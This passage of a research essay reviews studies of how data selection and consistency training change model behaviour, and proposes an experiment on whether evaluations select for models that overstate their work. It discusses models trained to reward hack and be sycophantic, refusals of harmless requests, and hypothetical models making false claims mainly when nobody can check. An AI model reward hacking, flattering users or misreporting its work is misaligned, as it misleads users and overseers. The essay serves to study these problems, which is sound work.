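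Both tools find correlations, so people may be responding to something else that tends to accompany a trait. Movva and colleagues tested one of their findings by changing the data. They used the feature for refusals to find harmful Arena examples and relabelled them, which improved a safety score by 37% without lowering overall performance. Such an experiment is better evidence than a correlation that a preference in the data affects what a model learns.

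### Following selected data into a model's behaviour

Developers also select the examples they train on. They often score a large collection and keep only the highest-scoring examples, which saves computing time. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) argues that this selection changes a model's behaviour much as a reward model would, and proposes a procedure called Alignment Drift Auditing to measure the change.

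The auditor fine-tunes copies of one model on different selections from the same collection, one of them random. Each copy gets the same amount of text and the same training settings. The auditor tests every copy on eight kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, and subtracts the results for the random selection from the results for the others. The auditor also labels the selected examples to see which traits are more common among them than in the whole collection.

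The paper's formula for the change in the data is a version of the covariance term in the Price equation:

shift in the average trait = Σ (wᵢ − 1/N) · aᵢ

where *aᵢ* is the trait in example *i*, *wᵢ* is the example's share of the selected data, and *N* is the number of examples in the collection. If the four candidate models were training examples, their shares would be 0, 0, ½ and ½, and the formula would again give 10.

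Zeng and colleagues applied the procedure to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a collection of about 300,000 examples. The table shows some of the results from keeping 10% of the text. In the first and third columns of figures, 1.31 means that the trait was 31% more common in the selected examples than in the whole collection.

| Selection method | Examples that agree with the user's premise | Sycophancy errors | Examples with refusal wording | Harmful requests refused |
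|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 1 | 24.7% | About 1 | 81.2% |
| Hardest for the model to predict | 1.31 | 28.5% | 1.25 | 76.9% |
| Highest quality score | 1.22 | 26.8% | 1.47 | 85.1% |
| Most diverse | 1.06 | 25.4% | 1.03 | 82.3% |
| Quality, with traits kept in balance | 1.04 | 25.2% | 1.05 | 81.9% |

The more a method favoured examples that agree with the user, the more sycophantic the model became. A developer who looked only at performance would have missed this, because the methods in the second and third rows had similar scores on ordinary tasks (70.8 and 71.6). The last method penalises any selection whose mix of traits differs from the whole collection's. It removed most of the extra sycophancy and scored 71.4 on ordinary tasks.

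The paper claims that the selected examples predict the direction of each change, but refusals are an exception. Choosing the hardest examples made refusal wording 25% more common in the data, yet the model refused fewer harmful requests. It did refuse more harmless ones, 11.3% compared with 9.6%. Counting a trait in the data evidently isn't enough to predict the direction of the change if the trait can mean different things in different examples.

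The paper's overall drift score also has a problem. By definition, a score of 1 equals the normal variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The table's four non-random methods score between 0.13 and 0.42, which would mean that all the changes together are smaller than this variation. Either the researchers calculated the score differently or the effects are too small to trust. The separate figures for each behaviour are easier to interpret, but they come from only three runs per method, so the study needs repeating.

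### A case where selection explained little

A model may change after training on selected data for reasons other than the selection. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines this problem in consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts. The researchers deliberately trained 108 open models to misbehave, each in one of four ways: reward hacking, sycophancy, emergent misalignment or reliance on misleading patterns in the data. They then fine-tuned each model on new answers it had produced.

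Some versions of the method produce several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. To find out whether this choice matters, the researchers defined a curve:

η(s) = the probability that an answer is misaligned, given that its score is *s*

If the curve rises with the score, choosing the highest-scoring answer makes misaligned answers more common, and choosing from more candidates strengthens the effect. If the curve falls, selection makes them less common. If it is flat, selection should make no difference, because misalignment has no covariance with the score and the selection differential is therefore zero.

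Most of the curves were nearly flat, with misalignment varying by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. One curve for a 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 47% to 56%. Even if the method always took answers from the worst tenth, it would raise the share of misaligned answers by only about 5 points, while reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points across the runs with models of that size. That gap is large, although 5 points isn't a strict limit, because a small bias in the training data could grow during training.

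The researchers also varied the number of candidate answers, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to reward hack. The table gives the change in reward hacking for three ways of scoring the candidates.

| Source of the score | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
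| Separate ranking model | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Model's own rating | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

These are probably relative changes from the starting rate of 22.8%, not percentage points, because the listed fall in a related experiment with the same starting rate is 39%.

With only one candidate, the method had nothing to select, but reward hacking still fell about as much as with any other number of candidates, or more. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning on new answers changed the model regardless of which answers the method kept. The source of the answers seemed to matter, since the fall in reward hacking shrank from 24.9% to 2.4% when the researchers replaced half of them with answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

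The results are noisy, however. Two versions of the replacement experiment started with no answers replaced, so their starting set-ups should have been the same, but reward hacking fell by 19.5% in one and 24.9% in the other. The fluctuations in the table may not mean much, but a strong effect of selection should have produced a steadier trend.

One curve did slope noticeably, showing that higher-scoring answers from the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama contained less reward hacking. An appendix describes this as a sign that selection should increase hacking, but by the paper's reasoning, selection should reduce it. Hacking in that model fell by about 15% on average, so selection may have contributed.

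Selection may also have increased sycophancy. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a single unscored answer to each prompt, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average. It rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five more elaborate methods of generating answers. However, the largest rise came from a method that has the model revise a draft, which doesn't involve choosing among candidates.

A more relevant test used an independent reward model to choose the answers, as many developers do. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, compared with 6 of 20 when the model was fine-tuned without selection, and that difference could easily be luck. Africa and Mani compare the 2 runs with the 10 expected by chance, but fine-tuning without selection is a fairer baseline.

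The study examines the selection of answers for training, and choosing among finished models could work differently. It still shows why a developer needs a comparison without selection. Someone who saw only the versions with several candidates would probably have attributed most of the change to the scores.

### Randomising the evaluation

None of these studies randomises the evaluation that developers use to choose among finished models. An experiment that did so could start with a single model and breed 30 separate lines from it, with ten lines assigned at random to each of three methods:

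- an AI judge that reads only the model's final report on a task
- the same judge with access to the source material and a log of what the model did
- a random choice.

In each generation, the researchers would make 16 variants of the line's current model by fine-tuning it on different random samples from a fixed collection of examples. They would then use the assigned method to choose one variant as the next parent. After five generations, they would compare the final models.

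The collection would need both honest and overstated reports, or the variants might not differ enough for selection to work. The judges' scores would never be used in training, so any difference between the three groups would have to come from the choice of models. The lines with random choices would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the models, as the single-candidate runs did for Africa and Mani.

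The comparison needs several lines for each method because a single line could drift far by chance. In Eicher's simulations without mutation, chance and the starting conditions largely determined how the population ended up. The researchers should also keep every discarded variant so they can calculate the selection differential in each generation.

The final test would use unfamiliar tasks like the one with the missing spreadsheets, and would vary who can see the log. Like any other test of aims, it would need to check whether the models can do the tasks and whether they recognize that they're being tested. The people running it shouldn't know how each model was selected.

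Two more groups would help if money allowed. One could use a judge with an unrelated bias, such as a preference for short sentences, to test whether any flawed evaluation has the same effect. The other could train models directly on the score of the judge that reads only the report, to compare selection with training pressure.

The basic experiment requires 2,400 variants. Africa and Mani fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in about 20 minutes on two Nvidia H200 processors. If testing takes another 40 minutes, each variant uses two processor-hours and the whole experiment uses 4,800, which would cost about $19,000 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. By Africa and Mani's figures, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about six times as much processor time, or about $115,000. Human judges would add $64,000 if each of the 1,600 variants that a judge has to assess received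 20 ratings at $2 each.

A much cheaper first step would be to make 200 variants of one model, draw random groups of 16 from them, and have each judge choose from the same groups. The computing would cost about $1,600. This experiment would measure the selection differential directly, but it couldn't show whether the trait carries over to successors or builds up over generations.

Several results of the full experiment would count against the idea that evaluations select for an aim of looking successful:

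| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The judge that reads only the report doesn't favour variants that overstate their work | This evaluation doesn't reward apparent success |
| It favours them, but later generations overstate no more than the randomly chosen lines | The trait doesn't carry over |
| Overstatement rises equally in all three groups | The fine-tuning data caused it |
| It rises most in the lines chosen by that judge, but only on tasks like those used for selection | The models have learned habits for particular tasks |
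| It rises most in those lines on all tasks, whoever can see the log | The models have a general habit of overstating their work |

The last two results would still show that selection had changed behaviour. Evidence for a goal would be strongest if the models selected by the judge that reads only the report made false claims on unfamiliar tasks mainly when nobody could check, while the models in the other two groups did not.

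Ten lines per method would detect only a fairly large effect. If lines bred by the same method typically differ by about 10 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13 points between two methods. The researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest effect they care about, and add more lines if it is below 13 points.
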